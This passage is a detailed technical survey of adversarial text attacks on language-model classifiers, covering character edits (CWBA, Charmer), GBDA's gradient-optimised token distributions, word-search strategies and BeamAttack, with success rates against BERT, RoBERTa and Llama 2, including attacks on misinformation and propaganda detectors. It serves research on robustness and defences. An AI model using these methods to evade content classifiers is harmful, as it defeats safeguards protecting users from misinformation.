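The most effective change was usually inserting a space against Amazon and Microsoft, and replacing a character against IBM and fastText. Li and colleagues suggest that embedding tables built from very large text collections already contain many common typos. A familiar misspelling may therefore have its own embedding, while a string such as "fo0lish" is more likely to be unknown.

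These figures are for commercial systems as they were in 2018. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problems in their next versions. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable the same companies' services are today.

### Character attacks on pretrained models

TextBugger did not attack BERT or its relatives. These models provide no gradients for single letters, so Liu and colleagues' attack on them, CWBA, replaces pieces of words to produce what looks like a typo.

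CWBA ranks the words by gradient and splits each selected word into at least three pieces. It keeps a long piece at the start and another at the end, and searches for replacements for everything between them. Gradient steps adjust a probability for every piece in the vocabulary, much as GBDA does for whole tokens. To keep the word recognisable, one penalty compares images of the old and new pieces, and another compares their lengths. In a Yelp review of a football team, "rock with six rings, baby" became "robk with six riigs, bacy", and these changes and one other switched the label from positive to negative.

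The classifier may split the finished word differently from the way CWBA built it. This happened to 31.2% of the altered words but caused the attack to fail on only about 3% of texts.

CWBA reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.3% to 4.0% on Yelp and from 93.0% to 5.4% on IMDB. On Yelp, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 8.4%, XLNet's to 5.5% and ALBERT's to 3.7%. The paper reports seven queries per Yelp review against BERT, compared with 543 for DeepWordBug, but that comparison is misleading because CWBA takes up to 300 gradient steps for each set of words it attacks, and every step runs the model forwards and backwards.

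Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, needs only the classifier's scores and makes far fewer edits. A sentence of L characters has 2L + 1 positions for an edit, counting the characters and the gaps around them, and SST-2 sentences average 214. Charmer first tests every position with a space, then tries other characters and deletions only at the 20 most sensitive. It ranks the positions again after each edit, so it can respond when one edit makes another word more important.

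The fast version of Charmer keeps only the most sensitive position, and against Llama 2 it first narrows the search to important tokens. The following results are for SST-2.

| Attack | BERT: success | BERT: characters edited | RoBERTa: success | Llama 2-Chat 7B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100.0% | 1.5 | 99.5% | – |
| Charmer, fast version | 100.0% | 1.7 | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 95.0% | 85.8% |
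| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 84.3% | 50.8% |
| CWBA | 72.9% | 8.6 | 49.8% | – |
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 61.1% | 41.9% |

Pretraining and subword vocabularies did not protect these classifiers. Charmer misled BERT on 64% of the sentences even when limited to one edit. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, resisted TextBugger and DeepWordBug much better than BERT did, but about 2.6 well-chosen edits were enough to mislead it. Older attacks can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. The TokSuite experiments also suggest that using larger models will not be enough to solve the problem, since Altıntaş and colleagues found the same differences between tokenisers at several model sizes.

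TextBugger does worse than DeepWordBug here, the reverse of the 2018 results. Its similarity limit probably explains much of this, because its successful texts had an average similarity of 0.91 to the originals, compared with 0.80 for DeepWordBug's. The targets and implementations also differed.

Charmer uses many queries to keep the number of edits small. With a 60-character alphabet, for example, the full version needs about 214 + 20 × 61 = 1,434 queries for each edit to an average SST-2 sentence. The fast version needs 214 + 61 = 275 and still succeeded on every sentence against BERT, so it is the better choice for an attacker who pays per query.

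## Optimising a distribution over tokens: GBDA

GBDA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at every position of the text, then adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent. At most positions, the original token keeps nearly all the probability. Where the probability moves to another token, the optimisation has selected both a position to change and its replacement. Most other substitution attacks build a single altered text one change at a time, and need a separate first step to choose which words to try.

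### A matrix instead of a text

GBDA stores the distribution in a matrix Θ, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, Θ contains n × V numbers. The softmax function turns row i into probabilities π_i, where π_i(j) is the probability of token j at position i.

Drawing one token from each row gives a complete text. GBDA looks for the Θ whose texts have the lowest average loss. Unlike the training loss, this loss is low when the target model gives a wrong label.

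The rows are independent, so some distributions often produce nonsense. Suppose the first position is split evenly between "New" and "Los" and the second between "York" and "Angeles". Half the draws will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". The attack has to concentrate the probability on one combination to produce sensible text reliably.

Gradient descent needs an input that changes smoothly with Θ, and a drawn token does not. Guo and colleagues therefore let the target model read an average of embeddings, weighted by the probabilities:

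e(π_i) = π_i(1) · e(1) + … + π_i(V) · e(V)

If "good" has the embedding (1, 0), "fine" has (0.6, 0.8), and their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the model receives the weighted average, (0.9, 0.2). If one token has all the probability, the average is that token's embedding. Backpropagation can now compute a derivative for every entry of Θ.

### Gumbel-softmax

GBDA optimises over random samples that resemble actual draws from the token distribution, rather than feeding the model average embeddings. With averages, the attack might settle on a blend of embeddings that misleads the model even though no real text drawn from the same probabilities does.

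It does this with Gumbel noise, g = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Adding separate noise to every entry in a row and taking the token with the largest total is exactly equivalent to drawing a token from the softmax probabilities. But "take the largest" has no useful derivative. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a second softmax:

π̃_i(j) = e^((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v e^((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T)

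T is the temperature. The closer it is to zero, the more of the weight goes to a single token. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Θ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Probability of being drawn | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Noise in this sample | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Θ plus noise | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Weight at T = 1 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Weight at T = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

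In this sample the noise favours token B. At T = 0.1 the model receives almost exactly B's embedding, while at T = 1 it receives a mixture of embeddings. A low temperature keeps the input close to a real token's embedding, but the weights then barely respond to small changes in Θ unless two tokens are nearly tied.

The paper gives no value for the temperature T. The code released with it, Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, leaves T at PyTorch's default of 1. The target model therefore still receives mixtures during optimisation, so a low loss does not guarantee that the drawn texts will work.

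### The three terms of the loss

The full loss is an average over such samples:

L(Θ) = average of [margin loss + λ_lm · NLL + λ_sim · (1 − R)]

The margin loss pushes the model towards a wrong label, NLL penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and R measures similarity to the original. The attacker chooses the two weights, λ.

**Margin loss.** Let φ_k be the target model's raw score for label k, before the scores become probabilities, and let y be the correct label. Then

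margin loss = max(φ_y − highest φ of any other label + κ, 0)

Suppose a news item scores 6 for World and 2 for Business, the next highest score, and κ is 5. The loss is 6 − 2 + 5 = 9. It reaches zero only when another label leads World by 5, after which only the other terms affect the gradient, as in TextGrad. Without the margin loss, no term would push the model towards an error. With κ = 0, that push would stop as soon as the samples crossed the boundary between labels, and many real draws would probably still be classified as World.

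**Fluency.** NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. A causal language model, which predicts each token from those before it, gives the text a likelihood:

NLL = −Σ log p(token i | tokens 1 … i − 1)

When a sample consists of token mixtures, the language model takes averaged embeddings as input, and each prediction is scored against all tokens in proportion to their weights. The language model must have the same vocabulary as the target because both use the same columns of Θ. No suitable model existed for BERT's vocabulary, so Guo and colleagues trained one on Wikipedia text.

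An example in the GBDA paper shows the effect of the fluency term. The original news item begins "Turkey a step closer to Brussels" and reports that the European Commission will approve accession talks. With the fluency term, the attack replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union" and moved the talks from Turkey to Barcelona. Without it, the headline became "Turkey a step closer to Uber", and the text contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". Both versions changed the label from World to Business. The version with the fluency term is much better English, but it describes a different event from the original.

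**Similarity.** R is the recall version of BERTScore, a measure that compares texts token by token. It uses contextual embeddings, in which a token's vector depends on the words around it:

R = Σ_i w_i · (highest similarity between original token i and any token in the altered text)

The weights w_i add up to 1 and are larger for rare tokens, so losing "pesticide" lowers R more than losing "the". R is at most 1, and λ_sim determines how much a drop in R adds to the loss. A drop from 1 to 0.9 adds 2 if λ_sim is 20, and 20 if λ_sim is 200. In the news example, removing a margin loss of 9 would outweigh the first increase but not the second.

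In a transfer test on AG News, Guo and colleagues lowered λ_sim, the weight on the similarity term, from 50 to 20 and 10. The changes to the text became more drastic, and the attack needed fewer queries to reduce the classifier's accuracy to a given level. They did not report a run without the similarity term. In such a run, only the starting values and the fluency term would keep the text close to the original, and the fluency term rewards any likely sentence, regardless of its meaning.

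The GBDA paper and its code differ in ways that affect replication. The paper's formula sums the negative log-likelihood over all positions, while the code averages it, which makes the fluency term about 40 times weaker for a 40-token text. The paper uses values of λ_sim between 20 and 200, but Facebook's script defaults to 1, which barely constrains the text to stay close to the original.

### From starting values to a finished text

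Every entry of Θ starts at zero except the one for the original token in each row, which starts at 12 or 15. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so the original token's initial probability is

e^12 / (e^12 + 30,521) = 0.84, or e^15 / (e^15 + 30,521) = 0.99

These look similar, but the difference adds up over a whole text:

| Starting value | Probability of the original token | Expected changes in 40 tokens | Chance of no change in 40 tokens |
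|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.84 | about 6 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.99 | about 0.4 | 69% |

These changes occur before any optimisation and are random, since all 30,521 other tokens are equally likely. With a starting value of 12, the attack has to remove random tokens as well as find harmful ones. If the starting value were much higher, the samples would hardly ever include a replacement.

The attack then proceeds as follows:

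1. Draw ten Gumbel-softmax samples from the current Θ.
2. Run them through the target model and the language model, and compute the average loss.
3. Compute the gradient and update Θ with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number.
4. Repeat for 100 steps.
5. Draw a real text from the finished distribution, one token per position.
6. Convert it to ordinary text, split it into tokens again and submit it to the target model.
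7. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise draw another text, up to 100 in total.

The learning rate is 0.3, and an Adam step is usually no larger than the learning rate. Over 100 steps, an entry can move by up to about 30, which is enough to overcome a lead of 15.

Step 6 is necessary because the same letters can be split into tokens in more than one way. The attack may choose "jui" and "cy" to form "juicy", but the tokeniser splits that word into "juic" and "y", so the model receives embeddings that the attack never tested. Guo and colleagues found that this kind of error affected about 2% of tokens, and the model usually still misclassified the affected texts. All their accuracy figures come from re-tokenised text.

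The procedure does not reject texts that are ungrammatical or that change the meaning. An attacker could add such a filter in step 7, since drawing more texts takes little compute, but Guo and colleagues check only the label.

### Results with access to the weights

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset. They targeted BERT, GPT-2 and an English–German version of XLM, a multilingual language model. DBPedia is a set of encyclopedia entries sorted by category. The MNLI results in the table come from changing only the second sentence of each pair.

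| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| AG News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 3.5% |
| Yelp | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.4% |
| IMDB | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 1.8% |
| MNLI (matched) | 81.7% → 2.8% | 76.9% → 5.4% | 84.6% → 5.5% |

These figures come from the published paper. In an earlier version, Guo and colleagues reported that BERT's accuracy fell to 2.5% on AG News and 3.0% on IMDB. The differences of about a percentage point in either direction roughly indicate how much the results vary between runs or settings. In both versions, GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy far more than TextFooler did. Guo and colleagues list BERT's accuracy under TextFooler as 12.6% on AG News and 13.6% on IMDB.

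People could often spot the altered texts. Guo and colleagues gave crowdworkers ten seconds to tell an altered text from an unmodified one. The workers were right 76% of the time for GBDA and 78% for BAE, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they noticed nothing, they recognised about half of GBDA's texts. The test did not measure whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

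Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtained much weaker results when they ran GBDA against BERT with default settings. It succeeded on 98% of MNLI pairs (TextFooler 92%), but on only 83% of SST-2 sentences (95%) and 42% of AG News items (79%). Their altered AG News texts were also much closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.93 compared with 0.80 in Guo and colleagues' experiment. A stronger similarity weight would explain both the lower success and the higher similarity. GBDA's success rate can vary even on one model and one dataset, because the attacker can trade similarity for success by changing λ_sim.

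### Transfer from GPT-2 to BERT

After optimising Θ, GBDA can sample any number of different texts from it, which makes the transfer attack from GPT-2 to BERT possible. In this attack, GBDA could draw up to 1,000 texts for each original. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after the attack, the average number of queries and the similarity to the original.

| Dataset | GBDA, transferred | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE |
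|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.8% / 107 / 0.69 | 10.6% / 213 / 0.63 | 12.6% / 357 / 0.57 | 13.0% / 419 / 0.75 |
| Yelp | 2.6% / 43 / 0.83 | 5.1% / 273 / 0.77 | 6.6% / 743 / 0.74 | 12.0% / 434 / 0.90 |
| IMDB | 8.5% / 116 / 0.92 | 11.4% / 454 / 0.86 | 13.6% / 1,134 / 0.86 | 24.0% / 592 / 0.95 |
| MNLI, second sentence | 2.3% / 37 / 0.75 | 7.9% / 19 / 0.55 | 9.6% / 78 / 0.57 | 25.4% / 68 / 0.88 |

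Accuracy was lowest under GBDA on all four datasets. GBDA needs only labels, while the other three attacks use confidence scores. It also needed the fewest queries except on MNLI.

Successful attacks took far fewer queries than failed ones. If a failed attack counts as the full 1,000 draws, the 8.8% of AG News items that BERT still labelled correctly contribute 88 of the average 107 queries per item. The remaining items then took about 21 draws each on average. The same calculation gives about 17 on Yelp and 34 on IMDB. An attacker who gave up on a text after 100 draws would probably lose few successes.

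The table's comparison of GBDA with the other attacks is weaker than it appears. Guo and colleagues state that all the attacks targeted the same BERT classifiers, but several of the figures for TextFooler and BERT-Attack are identical to those in the original papers, including the average of 1,134 queries on IMDB. These figures were probably copied, in which case those attacks were tested on different classifiers and different samples of text. The attacks also differ in their constraints, since TextFooler filters out unsuitable candidates while GBDA only penalises them in its loss.

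The query count also excludes computation on the surrogate. With ten samples at each of 100 steps, GPT-2 processes 1,000 samples forwards and backwards before the first query. Excluding this is fair for an attacker who pays per query or wants to avoid notice, since the target's operator never sees it. But comparing 107 queries with 357 is misleading as a measure of total computation.

The same Θ also worked against other models. On AG News, accuracy fell to 7.5% for ALBERT and 10.7% for RoBERTa. On IMDB, it fell to 13.1% for ALBERT, 17.4% for RoBERTa and 12.1% for XLNet.

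In all these tests, the surrogate was trained on the same data as the target, which a real attacker may not have. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-2 on one set of reviews and attacked a BERT classifier trained on the other. The attack lost little effectiveness when GPT-2 was trained on Yelp and BERT on IMDB, with BERT's accuracy falling to 11.1% after an average of 138 queries. It was less effective in the other direction, where BERT kept an accuracy of 26.1%, ten times as much as when both models were trained on Yelp, and the attack needed 319 queries. Perhaps a surrogate learns little from film reviews about what people praise or criticise in a restaurant, while what it learns from Yelp's wider range of businesses carries over better to films.

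### Substitutions only, and many parameters

GBDA can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them, because Θ has a fixed number of rows. It can therefore replace a two-token word only with exactly two tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the altered texts less natural.

They also call the distribution heavily over-parameterised. A 40-token text needs 40 × 30,522, or about 1.2 million, numbers to change a handful of tokens. At the released code's limit of 256 tokens, this rises to 7.8 million, and each step handles ten times as many because it draws ten samples. An attack takes about 20 seconds per text. Hou and colleagues designed TextGrad partly to avoid this computation.

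Tuning adds to the computation required. Guo and colleagues chose λ_sim and κ using held-out texts, so an attacker has to run the attack many times before using it on the target texts.

The most serious limit is that the similarity term does not protect the correct label. Guo and colleagues write that their MNLI examples keep most of the original meaning, but several do not:

| First sentence | Original second sentence | Altered second sentence | Predicted label |
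|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits "where available" | There is no assigned value for the maximum concentration | There is varying assigned value | Contradiction → entailment |
| A programme takes steps to make its board more representative | There isn't a fair representation of board members | There isn also a fair representation | Contradiction → neutral |
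| "You're the Desert Ghost." | You're a living desert camel | You're a living desert animal | Contradiction → entailment |

The first two changes remove a negation, and the third replaces a specific claim with a more general one. In the pesticide example, the new label is arguably right. The new label is also arguably right in one of the news examples from the earlier version of the paper, where an item predicting that the number of personal computers would double became one about "personal consumers", and the label changed from Science and Technology to Business. BERTScore rewards tokens that play a similar role in the sentence, and "no" and "varying" both come before a noun.

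### Gumbel Attack: training an attacker once

GBDA runs a new optimisation for every text. An earlier attack that used the same kind of noise did most of its computation in advance. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained two small networks, one to choose which k positions in a text to change and the other to choose what to put there. Gumbel-softmax makes both choices differentiable, so the networks can learn from the target model's gradients on a large set of texts. Attacking a new text then takes one run of each network.

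Their other method, Greedy Attack, does the same job by trial and error. It masks each word in turn to find the k most influential ones, then tries each of the 500 most frequent words in the data at those positions. An average IMDB review in their data has 326 words, so changing two of them takes about 326 + 2 × 500 = 1,326 queries.

Greedy Attack was far more effective than Gumbel Attack. With two words changed, it lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB by 75%, while Gumbel Attack lowered it by 25%. Gumbel Attack was the fastest method tested, even counting its training time averaged over the attacked texts. On IMDB, its altered reviews also lost less of their effect than Greedy Attack's when given to a different model.

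Neither method has a fluency or similarity term. In one review, "wonderfully crafted film" became "4 crafted film", and in another "interesting" became "script". Yang and colleagues relied on the small number of changes to keep the text understandable. On 200 IMDB reviews where both attacks succeeded, human accuracy fell by 7.5% for Gumbel Attack and 10.5% for Greedy Attack. With only two words changed in a review of over 300, most readers could still tell what the writer thought. GBDA's fluency and similarity terms matter more for short texts, where each word carries more of the meaning.

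### GBDA as a baseline

Researchers now use GBDA mainly to test defences and as a baseline for new attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses it as the white-box test of a defence for BERT, alongside TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. Testing a defence only with the attack it was trained against can make a model look much safer than it is. Hou and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on texts altered by TextFooler, which cut TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 from 82.8% to 43.6%, but GBDA's only from 85.7% to 79.7%.

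GBDA does badly when the altered text has to be a proper paraphrase. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on models that mark the part of an image described by a written query. An attack counted as successful only if it reduced the overlap between the marked area and the correct one by at least 5% and the new query passed strict checks of grammar and meaning. Against one such model, LISA 7B, GBDA succeeded on 11.0% of queries, even with retuned settings. Asking a language model to rephrase the query succeeded on 30.9%, and the paper's own attack, which rewrites whole sentences, succeeded on 48.7%. This is a harsh test for a method that can only swap tokens, but it also suggests that many of GBDA's successes elsewhere would fail a strict check.

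GBDA also did poorly in a 2023 competition, but this result is weaker evidence against the method itself. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition, in which entrants tried to recover hidden triggers, strings of text that make a tampered model produce a fixed output. Entries were scored from 0 to 1 on how well the recovered strings forced that output. GBDA scored 0.056 and the winning team 0.987. The winners used an improved version of GCG, a descendant of HotFlip that shortlists token swaps by gradient and then tests them. Standard GCG scored only 0.068, so most of the gap came from the winners' improvements and not from the choice between optimising a distribution and swapping tokens.

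## How much the order of words and the search method matter

Without gradients, an attacker needs at least one query per word to rank the words in a text, and two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the ranking is worth those queries. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT twice, once with ranked words and once with words picked at random. On MR, the ranked attack cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while the random one left it at 68.3%. The random attack was also much weaker on AG News (80.8% accuracy, against 12.5% with ranking) and SNLI (59.2% against 4.0%).

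Yoo and colleagues found in their 2020 benchmark of search methods that word order made almost no difference to an attack's success. With embedding neighbours as candidate replacements, their attack on BERT succeeded on 33.7% of Yelp reviews when it ranked words by the effect of deleting them, and on 29.9% when it took them in random order.

### When the random attack has to stop

Jin and colleagues stopped the random attack once it had changed the same share of words as the ranked attack did on average. On MR, that share was 16.7%, or about three words in a 20-word sentence. Yoo and colleagues let the random attack continue until the label changed or it ran out of words.

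Suppose a review has ten replaceable words, and only one of them can flip the label. An attack with a good ranking tries that word first and needs one change. An attack that picks words at random and can change at most three succeeds 30% of the time. Without that limit it always succeeds, but it tries 5.5 words on average.

The random baseline that Li and colleagues ran for TextBugger could also change only a fixed 10% of the words in a text, and it succeeded on at most 2.7% of texts.

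*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) later tested random order on MR without a limit on the number of changes. It removed all the benchmark's constraints and let the attack choose among each word's 50 nearest neighbours. Against BERT, random order succeeded on 99.6% of texts and changed 20.2% of the words, while deletion ranking succeeded on 99.8% and changed 16.4%.

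The limit probably doesn't explain all of Jin and colleagues' result. If an attack that picks words in random order has to change only about 20% of them on average, a limit of 16.7% should still allow many successes, yet their figures imply a success rate of 21%. TextFooler's filters leave fewer candidates, which would account for part of the difference. Some random picks may also have fallen on words with no usable substitute, and Jin and colleagues do not explain whether those picks counted towards the limit.

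Ranking words reduces the number of changes more than it raises the success rate. On the Yelp reviews that every search method attacked successfully, Yoo and colleagues' deletion ranking changed 6.85% of the words, compared with 8.18% for random order. In a 152-word review, that is about ten words instead of twelve.

HowNet synonyms are an exception: with them, deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of Yelp reviews and random order on only 72.3%. The likely reason is that the whole altered text had to keep a BERTScore of at least 0.9 with the original. Each useless replacement lowers that score and leaves less room for useful ones, so the constraint loosely limits the number of changes. With embedding neighbours, few words have any permitted substitute, so the attack is less likely to reach the limit.

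### Greedy, beam, genetic and particle swarm search

Some attacks rank the words at the start and change them in that order. Others keep reconsidering which word to change, which takes more queries. Yoo and colleagues compared four of these, allowing each word to be changed at most once.

Greedy and beam search work as they do in HotFlip, except that they measure the effect of each possible change at every step by querying the classifier instead of estimating it from gradients.

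Genetic search maintains a whole population of altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues introduced it for text attacks in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), where it had a higher success rate and changed fewer words than a simpler baseline without a population. In Yoo and colleagues' version, it works as follows:

1. Make 60 copies of the text. In each, pick a random word and insert its most damaging candidate.
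2. Stop if the best copy misleads the model. Otherwise, carry that copy over unchanged into the next generation.
3. Fill the other 59 places with "children". Draw two parents for each child, favouring the more damaging texts, and combine words from both.
4. Replace one random word in each child with its most damaging candidate, and return to step 2, for up to 20 generations.

Combining two parent texts can break a constraint that both satisfy. When this happens, Yoo and colleagues retry the combination up to 20 times, then use one of the parents. The original attack did not check combined texts against the constraints, so it had a larger search space.

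Particle swarm search also works with 60 texts, called particles. Zang and colleagues adapted it from a method for continuous spaces, in which particles move towards good positions. A text moves by copying words from a better text. The search records the best version each particle has reached and the best version found by the whole swarm. Particles mostly copy from their own best version early in the search, and mostly from the swarm's later.

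Every word position d has a velocity v_d, which determines the probability of copying the word there:

new v_d = ω · v_d + (1 − ω) · (I_own + I_swarm)

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_d))

The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. In the published formula, I is 1 where the particle's word matches the word in the best version it is compared with, and −1 where it differs. This makes copying less likely where it would change the text, so the signs are probably reversed. If they are swapped, a velocity of 0 and an ω of 0.8 give a new velocity of 0.4 and a 60% chance of copying where the particle's word differs from both best versions.

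After moving, a particle may also receive a random word replacement. The probability is 1 minus twice the share of words already changed, so it is 80% for a text with 10% of its words changed and zero once half have changed. This makes the search less likely to drift far from the original.

As texts get longer, the number of queries grows much faster for some methods than for others. The table applies Yoo and colleagues' growth formulas to texts with five candidates per word. The figures are only a rough guide to the maximum number of queries, because the formulas leave out smaller terms, such as the queries used for ranking, and an attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

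| Search | Growth | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | W · T | 100 | 200 |
| Greedy | W² · T | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Beam, b = 8 | b · W² · T | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Genetic | g · p · T | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Particle swarm | g · p · W · T | 120,000 | 240,000 |

W is the number of words, T the number of candidates per word, b the beam width, p the population size (60) and g the number of generations (20). The maximum number of tests in greedy search grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more words to test at each step and may need more steps. Genetic search tests candidates for only one word per text in each generation, so its maximum does not depend on length.

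### What the extra queries buy

These are Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT on Yelp with embedding neighbours. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, so an attacker would need more queries once failed attacks are counted.

| Search | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.18% |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2% | 55 | 6.16% |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% | 189 | 6.85% |
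| PWWS ranking | 35.3% | 259 | 4.36% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.06% |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.41% |
| Beam, b = 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.20% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.61% |

Greedy search uses about four times as many queries as deletion ranking, but it raises the success rate by six percentage points and halves the number of changed words. More exhaustive searches gain less per added query. Beam search with a width of eight uses nearly seven times as many queries as greedy search and raises the success rate by three points. Particle swarm search uses almost four times as many queries as the beam search for another 4.5 points, and it changes twice as many words.

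Genetic search is hard to justify here because greedy search beat it on all three measures. The benchmark covered 15 combinations of model, dataset and candidate source. Genetic search used more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 of them and had a higher success rate in only one.

On short texts, greedy search can instead need fewer queries than deletion ranking. On SNLI with embedding neighbours, it needed seven queries per success, against 22 for deletion ranking, and succeeded slightly more often (19.8% against 18.5%). Berger and colleagues found that, at the benchmark's similarity threshold, the average word in the embedding table has only 0.72 permitted neighbours, before any other filter. Testing every substitute can therefore take fewer queries than deleting every word.

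When queries were capped, Yoo and colleagues found that rankings did better at first on Yelp and MR, but greedy and beam search later overtook them. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranking for much longer texts. This advice is sound for an attacker who pays per query, but greedy search deserves more attention than they give it when the number of changed words matters.

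Gradient ranking saves queries, but it can succeed less often than random order. Against BERT on SNLI with HowNet synonyms, it succeeded on 68.4% of texts, compared with 82.6% for random order and 84.8% for deletion ranking. Yoo and colleagues do not explain this result. It may arise because the gradient describes small movements in embedding space, while HowNet's substitutes can be far from the original word. The attack may then use up its similarity allowance on words that look sensitive but have no damaging substitute. In an eight-word sentence, one or two wasted changes could prevent any more.

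### Candidates and constraints matter more

Changing the source of candidate words affected the success rate more than changing the search method. With deletion ranking against BERT on Yelp, the success rate rose from 33.7% with embedding neighbours to 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet. With embedding neighbours, the choice of search method changed the success rate by only 17 percentage points. In all five model and dataset pairs, random order with either WordNet or HowNet beat the best search method with embedding neighbours.

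Each source of synonyms came with its own constraints, so the comparison reflects those constraints as well as the synonyms. Only the embedding neighbours had to pass a word similarity threshold, because many dictionary words might be missing from the embedding table.

Published comparisons of complete attacks are therefore easy to misread. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded on 95.8% of SNLI texts against one classifier, compared with 70.0% for Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. This made TextFooler's simpler search look superior, but the attacks also had different constraints. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* ran both searches against BERT on MR with the same constraints:

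| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1%, 77 queries | 95.0%, 3,226 queries |
| Much stricter | 10.6%, 27 queries | 12.0%, 4,432 queries |

Genetic search was slightly more successful both times, but it took more than 40 times as much computation. Tightening the constraints lowered the success rate by about 80 percentage points, while switching search methods changed it by less than four.

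Any search method can work with any source of substitutes, so researchers can test the two separately. Zang and colleagues did this with three sources and three searches in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), and found that the search sometimes matters more. On IMDB reviews of up to 100 words, the PWWS search with candidates from embeddings and a language model succeeded on 62.5% of texts against BERT. Switching only the candidates to HowNet raised this to 80.5%, while switching only the search to particle swarm raised it to 93.6%. On SNLI, HowNet helped more, raising success from 42.4% to 66.3%, compared with 53.1% for particle swarm search. A thorough search can find more in a longer text because there are many more combinations of substitutes to try.

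Their figures for genetic search are less reliable. The row for genetic search with HowNet is identical in all six columns to the row for particle swarm search with embeddings, which is almost certainly a copying error.

Berger and colleagues go further and conclude that the benchmark's constraints are too strict for research on search methods. Their attack, which estimates the gradient from queries, had no better a success rate on MR than greedy search (20.4% against 20.6%). They also tried a crude method that visits the words in random order and tests one random permitted substitute for each. It succeeded on 11.5% of texts with about five queries, while greedy search used 35.

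Their criticism is partly right, because a clever search has few options when a word has at most two or three permitted substitutes. But the crude method still failed on almost half of the texts that greedy search changed successfully, so the choice of words and substitutes mattered.

In a test without constraints, the random method could go over the text repeatedly. It succeeded on 98.7% of texts with 16 queries, compared with 1,112 for greedy search, but it replaced 37.5% of the words, while greedy search replaced 9.2%.

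### BeamAttack and GAversary

Fazla and colleagues recently extended BeamAttack, which combines word ranking with beam search. The attack goes through the words in order of importance. For each word, it can substitute a word generated by RoBERTa, delete the word, or leave it unchanged. It tries these options in every text in the beam and keeps the best results. Once it has found a set number of texts that fool the classifier, usually ten, it returns the one closest in meaning to the original.

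On propaganda detection, BeamAttack misled an adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier on 97% of texts, compared with 32% for BERT-Attack. But it needed far more queries, an average of 10,287 compared with 118.

A wider beam improves the altered texts more than the success rate. In a test on 30 of the propaganda texts, a beam of 10 succeeded on 93% with 531 queries, and a beam of 20 succeeded on all of them with 1,334. A beam of 100 took 16,500 queries and raised the BODEGA score, which combines success with similarity in meaning and spelling, from 0.47 to 0.55.

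The table shows four of Fazla and colleagues' paired tests comparing LIME with masking one word at a time. Each cell gives success, queries and the BODEGA score.

| Task and target | LIME | Masking one word |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, BERT | 100% / 5,520 / 0.80 | 100% / 733 / 0.78 |
| Rumour detection, BERT | 70% / 16,343 / 0.54 | 90% / 5,947 / 0.69 |
| COVID-19 misinformation, RoBERTa, beam of 10 | 100% / 1,858 / 0.55 | 100% / 973 / 0.53 |
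| COVID-19 misinformation, RoBERTa, beam of 40 | 100% / 9,714 / 0.49 | 100% / 5,505 / 0.59 |

Whether masking or LIME gave the better word ranking for COVID-19 misinformation depended on the search settings. That may be chance, since the masking result with a beam of 40 comes from only ten texts. On fact checking, LIME did slightly better but needed more than seven times as many queries.

The automatic scores also make BeamAttack look better than it is. Human judges found that only 7% of a sample of its altered texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of the sample came from attacks on the hardened RoBERTa, but the result is consistent with how BeamAttack works. It uses RoBERTa to propose words that suit the context without regard to the original word, then uses a wide beam to test many of them for their effect on the classifier.

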